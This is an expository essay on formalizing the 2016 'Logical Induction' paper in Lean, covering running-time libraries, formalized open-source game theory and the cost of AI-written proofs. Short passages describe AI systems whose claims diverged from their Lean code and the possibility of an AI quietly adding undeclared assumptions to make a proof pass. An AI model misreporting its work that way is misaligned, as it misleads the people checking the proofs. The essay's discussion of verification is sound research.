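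Senellart and Gnatenko describe the work in other proof assistants as discouraging. Yannick Forster and colleagues built a framework for multi-tape Turing machines in Rocq and used it to verify a universal machine. After about 19,000 lines, they concluded that Turing machines were "inherently infeasible" for formalizing any result in computability or complexity. Gäher and Kunze then used Rocq to prove the Cook–Levin theorem, which states that the logic problem SAT is NP-complete. They measured time in a version of the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Frank Balbach proved the same theorem in Isabelle with multi-tape Turing machines.

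More recent work suggests that the verdict of Forster and colleagues is too strong. *Complexitylib*, a Lean library, includes deterministic, nondeterministic and probabilistic multi-tape machines, ways of combining them, and a universal machine with an explicit bound on its overhead. Without `sorry` or extra axioms, it proves the Cook–Levin theorem and the time hierarchy theorem (more time lets machines solve more problems). Cook–Levin requires machines that write an output, as do traders. Complexitylib is the existing library closest to what logical induction would need.

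Isabelle's machine models are also growing, and later projects reuse them. *Theory SAT_Not_Const_Time* imports the machines from the Cook–Levin proof to show that no machine can solve SAT in constant time. *Multitape Alphabet Reduction* (Salamon and Wehar, 2026) converts any machine with k tapes into one that uses only four symbols. If each original symbol takes b bits, the new machine needs at most (6k + 1) × b times as many steps, or 76 times as many for three tapes and sixteen symbols. Their *Multitape Alphabet Roundtrip* (2026) combines this with a second conversion and derives a bound for the pair from the earlier theorems, without reworking either proof. Formalizing traders would require the same kind of reuse, but these machines accept or reject inputs, so someone would still have to extend the results to machines that write orders.

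CSLib, a library that aims to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics, includes a lighter way to count steps. Its `TimeM` type, described by Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) in *CSLib*, attaches a running count of steps to the value that a function returns. The programmer inserts a "tick" wherever an operation should count. With a tick at each comparison, the programmer can prove that merge sort makes at most about n log₂ n comparisons on a list of length n. Barrett and colleagues warn that a user could put ticks in the wrong places, and they plan to add explicit machine models.

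`TimeM` would be convenient for estimating a particular trader's running time, but it can't define the class of efficient traders. It counts the running time of a Lean function with no ticks as zero, even if no program could compute the function, so every trader would count as efficient. CSLib's definitions `TimeComputable` and `PolyTimeComputable` avoid this by referring to an actual machine.

### The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

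The largest recent test of running time in Lean came in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time in the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that counts all the solutions in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

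Anthropic's and OpenAI's Lean proofs count steps on an idealized machine, while the papers state running times for a model of an ordinary computer, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). OpenAI's theorem takes formulas in a fixed standard encoding and limits the machine's running time and tape use, according to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). On November 6, Carlos Toledo, who is independent of both companies, reported Lean checks that connect the two models, though some of the connecting steps are still in prose.

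The choice between these models should not affect which traders count as efficient. Under the usual ways of counting time for memory access and arithmetic, a tape machine can simulate an ordinary computer by raising the running time to a fixed power. A polynomial bound therefore stays polynomial, and a 2^o(n) bound stays 2^o(n). A formalization of logical induction could use only the model with better library support.

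The refutations would be more useful as evidence that AI systems can write long proofs about running time than as a source of code. Each refutation analyses one algorithm and needs one running-time bound. Logical induction needs a bound for every trader in its proofs, and many of these traders contain an unspecified program, such as the one that writes out φₙ. If the ETH projects contain general lemmas about running machines in sequence or in loops, those could be reused, but the analysis of the 3-SAT algorithm could not.

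### Three ways to define an efficient trader

A formal file could replace polynomial-time traders with some other class C that is easier to handle. Two inclusions determine how much of the paper's theory would survive:

- If C contains every polynomial-time trader, a market that no trader in C can exploit also meets the paper's criterion. The existence theorem carries over.
- If every trader in C runs in polynomial time, any theorem about all markets that C cannot exploit applies to all the paper's logical inductors. The theorems about behaviour carry over.

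The first approach leaves C abstract and lists the properties that the proofs use. In Lean, the list could begin like this:

```
structure FeasibleClass where
  Mem : (List Bool → List Bool) → Prop
  comp : ∀ {f g}, Mem f → Mem g → Mem (g ∘ f)
  append : ∀ {f g}, Mem f → Mem g →
    Mem (fun x => f x ++ g x)
  list : ℕ → List Bool → List Bool
  list_computable : Computable₂ list
  covers : ∀ {f}, Mem f → ∃ k, list k = f
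```

`Mem f` means that the function `f`, from bit strings to bit strings, is in the class. The next two lines state that the class is closed under running one function after another and under joining two outputs. The last three provide a computable list that covers the class. Further lines would deal with size-bounded loops and step-limited simulation.

The theorems would apply to polynomial time only after someone proved that it has these properties. A careless list of properties might contradict itself, and then the theorems would hold only because no such class exists. Adding the harmless-looking line `Mem (fun x => list x.length x)` would come close to doing this, because it would let the class run its own list, and the diagonal argument above would then produce a contradiction.

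An example of a class with all the properties would rule this out, and Mathlib has one, the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that a program can compute using only loops, if the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before that loop starts. They always halt, so a program can list them without clocks. Mathlib contains proofs that they are closed under composition and many operations on lists. Mathlib's inefficient encoding is not a problem here because primitive recursive functions can take far longer than exponential time.

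Someone could formalize the whole theory for primitive recursive traders without a machine model. No polynomial-time trader could exploit the resulting market either, because polynomial-time functions are primitive recursive. But the theorems about behaviour proved this way would not cover every logical inductor under the paper's definition, which allows markets that only traders needing more than polynomial time can exploit.

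The second approach defines C with a small programming language in which every program runs in polynomial time. Alan Cobham found one in the 1960s. Its programs combine a few simple functions on binary numbers by composition and by loops over the digits of an input, with a size limit on each loop's result. One of these functions, called smash, turns inputs with a and b digits into a number with ab + 1 digits, which allows the number of digits to grow polynomially. The list of traders is then the list of programs, so it needs no clock.

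Such languages can be awkward to program in. In Cobham's, a loop goes through the digits of only one number, but bitwise XOR has to read the digits of two numbers at the same time. Fortnow's definition of XOR uses four helper functions and a counter made with the smash function. A language that is easier to use could have XOR and string operations built in, provided that someone proved they run in polynomial time.

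A restricted form of second-order logic is another such language. Senellart and Gnatenko define P as the class of problems it can express, and they prove 73 completeness theorems in Lean with definitions of this sort. Their library handles yes-or-no questions, but a trader can be reduced to the question "is the ith bit of the day-n order a 1?" together with a polynomial limit on the order's length. Their definition of P requires the input's elements to be ordered, and the days from 1 to n already are.

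With either language, the theorems would be about traders written in that language. Proving that these are exactly the polynomial-time traders again requires a machine model, for both inclusions. *LFPL* (2026), which mechanizes a small functional language, shows what one of them involves. It simulates a Turing machine inside the language to prove that the language can express every polynomial-time function whose output is no longer than its input. The simulation has to make room for the machine's tape and repeat the machine's step polynomially many times. The limit on output length would be a further obstacle for traders, whose orders can be much longer than n symbols.

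The third approach uses machines from the start. It is the only one that gives the paper's definition directly, but it requires proving a machine-level time bound for every trader, which is the kind of proof Fortnow found so laborious.

Combining the last two approaches would avoid most of this work. The file would define efficient traders with clocked machines, so the existence theorem would apply directly to polynomial time. It would use a small language only to write the traders that appear in proofs. Someone would have to prove once that a compiler turns every program in the language into a polynomial-time machine that computes the same function. Because the clocked machines already cover all the efficient traders, the language would need only enough operations to write the particular traders that the paper uses. The unspecified programs inside those traders would be supplied as machines.

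## Alignment theorems that have been machine-checked

Researchers have used Lean to check several theorems from fields close to logical induction. The largest of these projects concerns open-source game theory, the study of programs that read each other's source code before they act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports about 159,000 lines of Lean, which settle some open problems and refute a published example.

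### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements about these programs, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

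Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. The theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, where □φ is the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in PA", then PA proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, and both FairBots cooperate.

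To prove Löb's theorem, take a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies one. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has one too.
2. PA can reproduce the work of checking the proof of ψ, so □ψ also has a proof.
3. Together these give a proof of φ, and φ then follows from the assumption □φ → φ.

PA has now proved □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so it also proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ, and φ follows from □ψ and □ψ → φ.

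FairBot may search forever for a proof. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") avoids this by considering only proofs of at most k symbols. Step 2 then needs more care, because proving that another proof exists uses some of those k symbols. Andrew Critch, who also worked on logical induction, published a bounded version of Löb's theorem in 2019. It assumes that verifying a proof of ℓ symbols inside the system takes at most a fixed multiple of ℓ symbols. Under this assumption, two DupocBots cooperate whenever k is large enough.

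### What the 159,000 lines contain

Critch's theorem covers any proof system that meets a list of conditions, whereas Duclaux and colleagues chose one system, S. S is PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Programs are trees, like the trees for expressible features, and one kind of node searches for a proof. These searches would take far too long to run, so the code defines what a program plays by whether a short enough proof exists, and a theorem then establishes the outcome of each match.

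The project builds on Saitou and Noguchi's *Foundation*, a Lean library for mathematical logic that depends on Mathlib. Someone who trusts that library still has to read ten definitions, all restated in one file. Two define the language and axioms of S and the length of a proof, and a third is the formula for "has a proof of at most k symbols". Three more encode programs as numbers and give programs and formulas names that sentences of S can use. Three others specify the form of a hypothesis with open slots, which sentence a program searches for, and how a simulated program refers to the players. The last defines what a program plays.

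The code contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, statements and architecture, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. The work took about two months, with changes recorded on 23 days.

| Part of the project | Lines of Lean | Days with changes |
|---|---|---|
| System S, programs, and Löb's theorem with step 2 assumed | 23,000 | 4 |
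| Proof of step 2 | 96,000 | 5 |
| Outcomes of matches | 20,000 | 8 |
| Programs with partial information about opponents | 14,000 | 2 |
| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 | 5 |

Sixty percent of the code goes to proving that S can verify its own proofs within a reasonable bound. The bound is a polynomial of degree 16, which is weaker than the fixed multiple Critch assumed. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is at most a power of log k, which is much less than k.

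Duclaux and colleagues first assumed step 2 to prove that two DupocBots cooperate, then proved step 2. A formalization of logical induction could proceed in the same order by using an abstract class of efficient traders and leaving the proofs about polynomial time until last.

### Matches settled and matches left open

Critch, Dennis and Russell asked in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues answer this with a symmetry. Exchanging the two action constants throughout a proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length. CupodBot is DupocBot with the actions exchanged, so the two must play opposite actions against each other. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

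This argument depends on how S encodes the actions. If "cooperate" were the number 0 and "defect" the number 1, exchanging them could turn an axiom of arithmetic into a falsehood. Duclaux and colleagues therefore left the two values unspecified, stated the extra axiom in both orders so that the exchange adds no symbols, and constructed program names that change correctly under the exchange. The theorem applies to S, and another encoding would need its own argument.

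The project covers twelve programs, which makes 78 pairings, counting each program paired with itself. Lean theorems decide 69 of them. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, which arises when one program has to prove that another program's search fails.

Such a proof can be longer than the search budget. For example, suppose a program searches the proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate and the proved sentence would be false, which cannot happen in a sound system. The search therefore fails and the program defects. "This program defects against itself" is then true, but all its proofs have more than k symbols.

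One of the nine open matches is between DupocBot and a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot. The program finds no such proof against DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove this within its own budget of k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that if it can, there would be a proof in S, about k symbols long, that S has no contradiction of about that length. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that ruling out contradictions of up to n symbols takes at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. The Lean theorem states that both programs cooperate if DupocBot's proof fits within its budget, and that otherwise DupocBot defects against a cooperator.

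### The program that always defects

Critch, Dennis and Russell also describe DIMCID, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. They state in Example 5.3(a) that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. This looks right, since DIMCID can't make CooperateBot defect.

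However, for large k DIMCID defects against every program. Let p be "DIMCID defects against this opponent" and q be "the opponent defects against DIMCID". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q. Its behaviour therefore satisfies

p ↔ □ₖ(p ∨ q),

where □ₖ means "has a proof of at most k symbols". Suppose p has such a proof. Then p ∨ q has one as well, because it follows from p, and so DIMCID defects and p is true. S can verify this reasoning, so it proves □ₖp → p. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p has a proof for every large enough k. DIMCID defects, whatever q is.

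Against CooperateBot, q is false. The implication "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is still true, because DIMCID does not cooperate and an implication with a false premise is always true. A proof that DIMCID defects is enough to make it defect.

The written version of this refutation also skips a small step. Deriving p ∨ q from p takes extra symbols, which a Lean proof has to account for, and a proof of p that used the whole budget would leave no room for them. Limiting the proof of p to half the budget fixes this. For a fixed opponent, the lengths of p and q grow only like log k, so the extra symbols fit into the other half when k is large, and Löb's theorem can be applied with the smaller budget.

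The result also settles another question from the 2022 paper by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect when they play each other. The argument is short enough that a careful reader could have found it without Lean, but the formalization gave Duclaux and colleagues a reason to work through the published examples one at a time.

### How large k has to be

These theorems hold for large enough k, but no one has computed how large k must be. Duclaux and colleagues often show that a proof exists by using Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof of any sentence that holds in every model of the axioms but gives no bound on the proof's length.

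*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026) lists the missing threshold as an open problem. The general problem is to determine how long the shortest proof of φ can be if □φ → φ has a proof of k symbols. For the bounded FairBot, Levine asks for a proof, in a specific proof system, of the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires. This presumably means that the system itself can verify that the budget outgrows the proof length the argument needs. Levine also asks for "the repaired cooperation argument" to be used in that system to calculate a budget above which two copies cooperate. So Levine does not treat the original argument as finished for any particular system. The Lean proof for S no longer relies on Critch's efficiency assumptions, but it does not supply the budget.

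### Smaller projects

ModalAgents, part of a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns, formalizes the 2014 theory of modal agents by Bárász and colleagues, which sets no limit on proof length. A modal agent is one whose action depends only on which statements about its opponent are provable. These statements concern how the opponent plays against the agent itself and against simpler agents. A mechanical procedure can work out the outcomes of matches between modal agents, and Critch, Dennis and Russell mention a Haskell program fast enough to run tournaments among dozens of them.

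The procedure evaluates formulas at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and counts □φ as true at a stage if φ was true at every earlier one. For an unbounded DIMCID the formula is p ↔ □(p ∨ q). Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so □(p ∨ q) is true there, and so is p. Since p ∨ q is then true at stage 0, p is also true at stage 1, and the same reasoning applies at every later stage. This short calculation is enough to show that the unbounded DIMCID always defects too, whereas most of the difficulty in the larger project comes from counting symbols.

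*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) describes a Lean formalization with nine programs and a bounded proof search. People wrote proofs for all 45 pairings by hand, and an AI pipeline then re-proved 40 of them on its own. So individual results can take little work once the definitions and main lemmas exist.

Another project concerns natural latents. A natural latent of two random variables X and Y is a third variable that explains the dependence between them and that can be recovered from either one alone. In the stochastic version, X and Y each carry all the information about the latent that the pair carries. In the deterministic version, each fixes its value. The theorem states that a good stochastic latent V guarantees a good deterministic one Γ:

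I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × (I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)).

Here I measures shared information, H measures remaining uncertainty, and C is a constant that works for all finite X and Y. David Lorell and John Wentworth thought they had a proof with C = 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step. In 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell had a Lean proof with C = 1771, which he had not studied closely and considered unfit to write out in prose. Other people, also working with AI models, lowered the constant to 698, then 96, then below 7, all in Lean.

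Someone else had already formalized the same conjecture by hand, and a short additional proof connected the two versions. This is good evidence that the formal statement means what it should. An extension to more than two variables was meant to cover latents recoverable from any single variable, but the formal theorem covered latents recoverable from all but one of the variables. Its contributor noticed the mismatch after reviewing and approving the formal statements. Lean had accepted the proof because it was valid for the theorem as stated.

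Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 is much simpler. Two people start with the same prior probabilities and receive different information. If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the probabilities are equal. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson credits the Lean proof to Scott Kominers and a group at the company Axiom Math. The code in Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* includes the output of the company's AI system, AxiomProver, and a version that people cleaned up.

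A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that the formalization had weakened the theorem's main assumption. Let C be the smallest event that contains the true state and is common knowledge. The first person's information divides C into pieces, and that person gives E the same probability, q₁, on each piece. Averaging over the pieces, the first person's prior gives Pr(E|C) = q₁. The second person's prior likewise gives Pr(E|C) = q₂. The theorem therefore requires the priors to agree only on Pr(E|C). But assuming that they agree on it is equivalent to assuming q₁ = q₂, which is the theorem's conclusion. Aaronson had asked what the formalization had taught anyone, and this equivalence gives some reason for his scepticism.

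*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* checks a theorem about debate, in which a verifier with little computing time judges arguments from more powerful provers. The formalization measures time only by the number of queries to an outside source of answers, and it omits the original paper's bounds on memory. Like CSLib's `TimeM`, this measure could not define an efficient trader, because it doesn't count computation between queries.

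### How logical induction compares

The game theory project by Duclaux and colleagues is unusually long. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 completed formalizations that total about 3.2 million lines. They average 15,000 lines, a tenth of the length of the game theory project. A formalization of the existence theorem for logical inductors should be closer to that average, because it needs truth tables, finite sums and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and no sentence in it has to refer to proofs or programs. The polynomial-time version would require the kind of material that made the game theory project long, and so would theorems about sentences that refer to their own prices.

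Duclaux and colleagues could import a treatment of proofs as numbers from Foundation, but had to build the theory of proof length themselves. A formalization of logical induction could similarly use mature libraries for computability, but the libraries for running time are much less developed. Importing code also creates maintenance work. When Lean Pool moved from a test release of Lean 4.34 to the final one, 97 of its 191 projects stopped compiling and AI agents had to repair them.

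Logical induction has clearer definitions to start from than open-source game theory did. Garrabrant and colleagues specify the market, the traders and exploitation exactly, whereas Duclaux and colleagues had to design a proof system before they could state their theorems. Aumann's theorem was easier still, because economists had used its definitions for fifty years. The definitions in logical induction are long, however, and the natural latents episode shows that even someone who knows the subject can approve a formal statement that is slightly wrong. As a precaution, two people could formalize the criterion separately and then prove their versions equivalent, which would take little work.

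### Errors to expect in the 2016 paper

The DIMCID mistake concerns an example whose answer seemed obvious. Similar mistakes could occur in the examples and remarks of "Logical Induction", which readers have less reason to check than its theorems. They are less likely in the theorems about sentences that refer to their own prices, because the paper proves them. These theorems also concern limits, so a few extra symbols or a fixed delay usually make no difference, whereas a few extra symbols can put a proof over a fixed budget.

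A more serious possibility is an invalid step inside a long proof, as in the first natural latents argument. The slips in the paper's construction of a logical inductor were harmless, but they show that the appendices contain errors. A mistake in one of the traders used in the proofs about behaviour could often be repaired by adjusting the trader's orders, and would affect only the theorems that rely on that trader.

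The existence theorem is the least likely to have a real gap in its proof, because the proof is short and Kosoy proved a similar result in a different setting. Gaps are most likely in the proofs with more complicated traders, such as those that simulate a slow deductive process to find out whether their earlier bets have been settled. These proofs have to show that the trader runs in polynomial time and that its possible losses stay bounded, and a written proof can easily assert either point in a sentence without fully justifying it.

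## Attempts to machine-check logical induction, the cost and the delay

General web searches and searches of research preprints found no completed machine-checked version of logical induction as of early December 2026. The closest project uses Lean to check new theorems about logical inductors, but it may assume the results of the 2016 paper without checking them.

Lean Pool, the archive of finished Lean projects, has no version either. Ilin lists all 211 projects it held on September 21, 2026. Several cover closely related topics, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the existence of Nash equilibria by way of Brouwer's theorem, and the theory of programs with outside sources of answers. The absence is some evidence that no finished version exists, because AI agents search daily for finished Lean projects to add, both old and new. But the archive accepts only complete work under two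 permissive licences, so an abandoned or unlicensed attempt would not appear in it.

Levine's September 2026 survey covers both logical induction and cooperation between programs that read each other's code, but it reports a machine check only for the second. A little-known attempt to machine-check logical induction could still exist. Ruling that out would require searching Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* (a catalogue of research papers translated into Lean), Lean's package index Reservoir, the Isabelle Archive of Formal Proofs, Levine's repository of open problems and GitHub.

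### A project about trust between logical inductors

*what comes with cheap math*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the nearest project. Its author worked with Anson Berns, probably the A. M. Berns whose Lean library includes ModalAgents. They use logical induction to model human intellectual progress and the improvement of AI systems, and ask when people in the model can justifiably trust the AI. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work over about two months, with instructions to verify everything in Lean.

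The author asked the AI whether the Lean code matched the claims made in English and studied the arguments in ordinary written form, but had not read the Lean proofs or even the statements of the theorems. These checks exposed large gaps between the claims and the code several times, and the author expects that more remain.

How much of the 2016 paper such a project checks depends on what its theorems assume. Two versions of a theorem about trust could begin like this:

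```
theorem trust₁ (P : ℕ → Sentence → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ T, Efficient T → ¬ Exploits D T P) : Claim P

theorem trust₂ (P : ℕ → Sentence → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ φ, ∃ p, Tendsto (P · φ) atTop (𝓝 p)) : Claim P
```

The first version assumes only that no efficient trader exploits the prices `P`. If the argument needs prices to converge, someone has to prove in Lean that they do. The second version assumes convergence, so it relies on the paper's proof of that theorem without checking it. Neither version needs `sorry` or an extra axiom, and `#print axioms` would not distinguish them because it does not list a theorem's hypotheses. It is unclear from the post which kind of theorem the project contains.

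It is normal practice for a machine-checked proof to assume a published result, as long as the author discloses the assumption. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, a theoretical computer science paper from November 2026, has Lean code for every numbered definition, statement and proof step of its own argument. Most of the results it cites from other papers are hypotheses in the code, and the paper states this.

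An undeclared hypothesis can make a theorem empty. Suppose an AI system gets stuck on a proof about trust and adds the assumption that some program can compute how soon the price of each provable sentence gets close to 1. No such program exists for any logical inductor over PA, because it could be used to decide which sentences are provable. Lean would still accept the theorem, even though it would apply to no logical inductor over PA. The post's author says more generally that it is "easy to fudge things by adding assumptions".

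One public plan mentions formalizing the theory itself. *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean* is a request for donations on Manifund, a website that funds research and charitable projects. The applicant, a mathematician with some Lean experience, lists logical induction among several bodies of work the project could cover and asks for $7,000 to $30,000. The page shows no bids.

### Reasons for the delay

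"Logical Induction" appeared in September 2016, so people have had ten years to formalize it. Missing libraries account for part of the delay. Ilin observes that Mathlib lacks the definitions and theorems for much of research-level mathematics, and that strict human review keeps its growth linear. Logical induction needs Brouwer's theorem, which Mathlib lacked, and a theory of running time, which is still underdeveloped in every proof assistant.

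The general existence theorem, which covers any list of traders, does not involve running time. HOL Light and Isabelle both had Brouwer's theorem before 2016, and the rest of the argument uses truth tables and sums. An experienced Isabelle user could have formalized this theorem as soon as the paper came out. Missing libraries are therefore a good explanation for why there is no complete formalization, but they don't explain well why there isn't even a partial one.

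The logic libraries have improved a lot since then. FormalizedFormalLogic, the group behind the Foundation library, lists the completeness theorem for first-order logic, both incompleteness theorems and Solovay's theorem, which describes exactly which general laws of provability PA can prove. The paper's theorems about PA and about sentences that refer to their own prices could build on these. Lean Pool's handwritten version of the incompleteness theorems has 55,430 lines, so this part alone would have been a large project in 2016.

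Few people know both proof assistants and this corner of AI theory. The evidence for a skills barrier is mostly about proof assistants in general. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from the University of Washington's programming languages group (UW PLSE), describes a student who wanted to formalize their own paper. The student had taken a class on proof assistants but had little other experience with them, and hadn't enjoyed using them. A decision theory researcher is unlikely to learn these tools casually if a programming languages student finds them unpleasant.

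Some people had both skills. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced the Lean proof of the debate theorem seven years after the logical induction paper. He called it "a fairly simple theorem" and said that proving it was fun and helped him learn the differences between Lean 3 and Lean 4. A short theorem suits those aims better than a paper of about 130 pages, but it is unknown whether Irving or anyone else with both skills considered logical induction.

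Another possible reason is that nobody urgently doubted the proofs. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the other cases. People formalized the natural latents theorem after two readers had found an invalid step in the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues wanted machine-checked outcomes for matches between programs and an easier way for AI tools to search for new proofs, and they had a list of unsettled matches to work on. The theorems in "Logical Induction" already have proofs, and the known slips in its construction are harmless.

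Researchers also moved to other questions, and this is better documented. MIRI lists the paper under its past work on alignment. *Market Logic I* redesigns the market to avoid assuming classical logic, and the trust project applies the theory to a new problem. These moves probably delayed a formalization, though this is an inference, because someone who plans to replace a definition has little reason to spend months entering the old one into a proof assistant.

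The last explanation is that the theory was meant to clarify what good reasoning is, and a theory with that purpose doesn't need a machine-checked proof. Andrew Critch, in *abstract open problems*, places logical induction in a series of increasingly realistic models of ideal reasoning. Bayesian inference describes a reasoner with no computational limits. Logical induction, the next step, is about what it means for a Turing machine to manage its uncertainty about mathematics. A reader can learn this from the theory even if an appendix contains a minor error. Critch's description supports the claim about the theory's purpose, but it is again an inference that this purpose discouraged formalization. It can't be a complete explanation, because Aumann's agreement theorem has a similar purpose and people have formalized it.

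For most of the ten years, the most likely explanation is a combination of these. The work would have taken an expert months and was expected to confirm theorems people already believed. It now takes much less labour, so a lack of interest is a better explanation than a lack of tools.

### What the work costs now

The clearest cost figures come from *Clawristotle*, a repository with two Lean projects from 2026. The first proves a theorem about the steady states of a plasma governed by the Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations. The second proves Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, that certain algebraic invariants of a space are zero above its dimension. In both, people chose the theorem, fixed the definitions and audited the final statement, while AI agents wrote the code and searched for proofs.

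| | Landau project | Grothendieck project |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 10,445 | 5,061 |
| Duration | 10 days | 35 days |
| Cost of using the AI models | about $6,300 | about $15,000 |
| Cost per line | about $0.60 | about $3 |

The second project produced half as many lines, took more than three times as long and cost more than twice as much, so the length of the finished code is a poor guide to the cost. If the existence theorem for logical inductors took 15,000 lines, about the average for Lean Pool, then at the two projects' rates the AI would cost between $9,000 and $44,000 and the work would take between two weeks and three and a half months.

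These estimates exclude labor costs. In the Manifund proposal, the smallest budget is $3,500 a month for two months, of which $3,000 is salary and $200 is for AI. The AI budget would not cover even the Landau project at the prices in the table. However, the applicant may be counting on a flat-rate subscription, which can provide much more use for the same money. The student in Washington used one that someone else paid for, and said that because the task consumed so many tokens, it "definitely would not have been possible without" the subscription.

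AI systems have also improved since the Grothendieck project ended in May. For the November paper on arithmetic progressions, AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The human author chose the questions, edited the paper, reviewed the proofs in its appendix and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Lean Pool contains a 641,073-line AI-written project on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. A formalization of logical induction would almost certainly be much shorter, so its size should no longer be an obstacle.

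This type of work also suits AI systems. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a project in which a person planned the main proofs and wrote the formal statements, then delegated the details to Claude. Many of these details were inductions on the structure of formulas. On paper, a logician works out a few cases and omits the rest, but a proof assistant requires every case. Reorganizing the existing library and mechanizing a classification theorem took about three weeks, apart from some finishing work. Machine-checking logical induction requires several similar induction proofs, with a case for every operation in a trader's formula.

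Page count is a poor basis for estimating the cost of the whole paper, because the pages vary greatly in difficulty. The proof that MarketMaker prevents exploitation is short on paper and should be short in Lean. The claim that a certain trader runs in polynomial time may take half a sentence on paper and hundreds of lines in Lean. In the open-source game theory project, 60% of the code went into one step of a three-step argument. If all the theorems about behaviour needed a project of that size, about 159,000 lines, the cost at the rates in the table would be between $96,000 and $470,000, a range too wide for planning. A better estimate would come from formalizing one theorem about behaviour in full, including its trader's running time, and seeing how much of the code the next theorem could reuse.

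### What a formalization would be good for

The most direct benefit would be finding errors, especially in the longer proofs about traders. This benefit grows as people build on the theory, which weakens the objection that such an error could probably be fixed and that no working system depends on the theorem. If the trust project takes a theorem from the 2016 paper as a hypothesis, Lean will not check that theorem, and an error in it would affect every result that depends on it.

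A formalization would also provide reusable definitions. Anyone starting another project on logical inductors could import the criterion instead of writing a new version or trusting an AI system to write one. Irving mentioned a similar benefit in 2023, when the debate project left "the basic setting" in place for later results.

One objection to machine-checking logical induction is that researchers keep changing the definitions. In *Market Logic I*, the goods on the market need not be sentences, so the truth tables in a formal version of the 2016 criterion would be of no use there. Other parts could still be used. For example, the Lean statement of the Fixed Point Lemma requires only that each share pay between $0 and $1, as the goods in *Market Logic I* do. Anyone who builds a market from continuous orders on such goods could use the lemma unchanged.

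The most ambitious argument is that AI systems will soon produce theory faster than people can check it. Manifund's *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, a proposal for a four-month project on the theory of how neural networks work internally, warns of automated research whose results look convincing but are "quietly wrong". Requiring every proof to pass Lean's kernel would prevent this for mathematical claims. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that informal review by experts will not keep up with AI-generated proofs. With Lean, people would only need to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

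The trust project suggests that this leaves a lot for people to do. Its author points out that Lean cannot distinguish a good model of the world from a bad one. The project's own model ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, for example, and a perfect formal proof would not change that. After two months, the author had spent a couple of weeks trying to understand the results personally and expected a first draft to take at least a couple more weeks. The author could not say with confidence that the method was faster than ordinary research. Formalizing logical induction would help with part of this, because everyone could be sure what "logical inductor" meant and which theorems held. The author would still have to decide whether logical inductors are a good model of people and AI systems.

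### Objections to doing it

Levine asks, "of all the theorems we might prove, which ones deserve the effort?" Logical induction doesn't look like a strong candidate, because its algorithm is far too slow to run and no AI system in use depends on it. The applicant on Manifund concedes that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. A Lean expert who works on logical induction for three months has less time to work on that problem.

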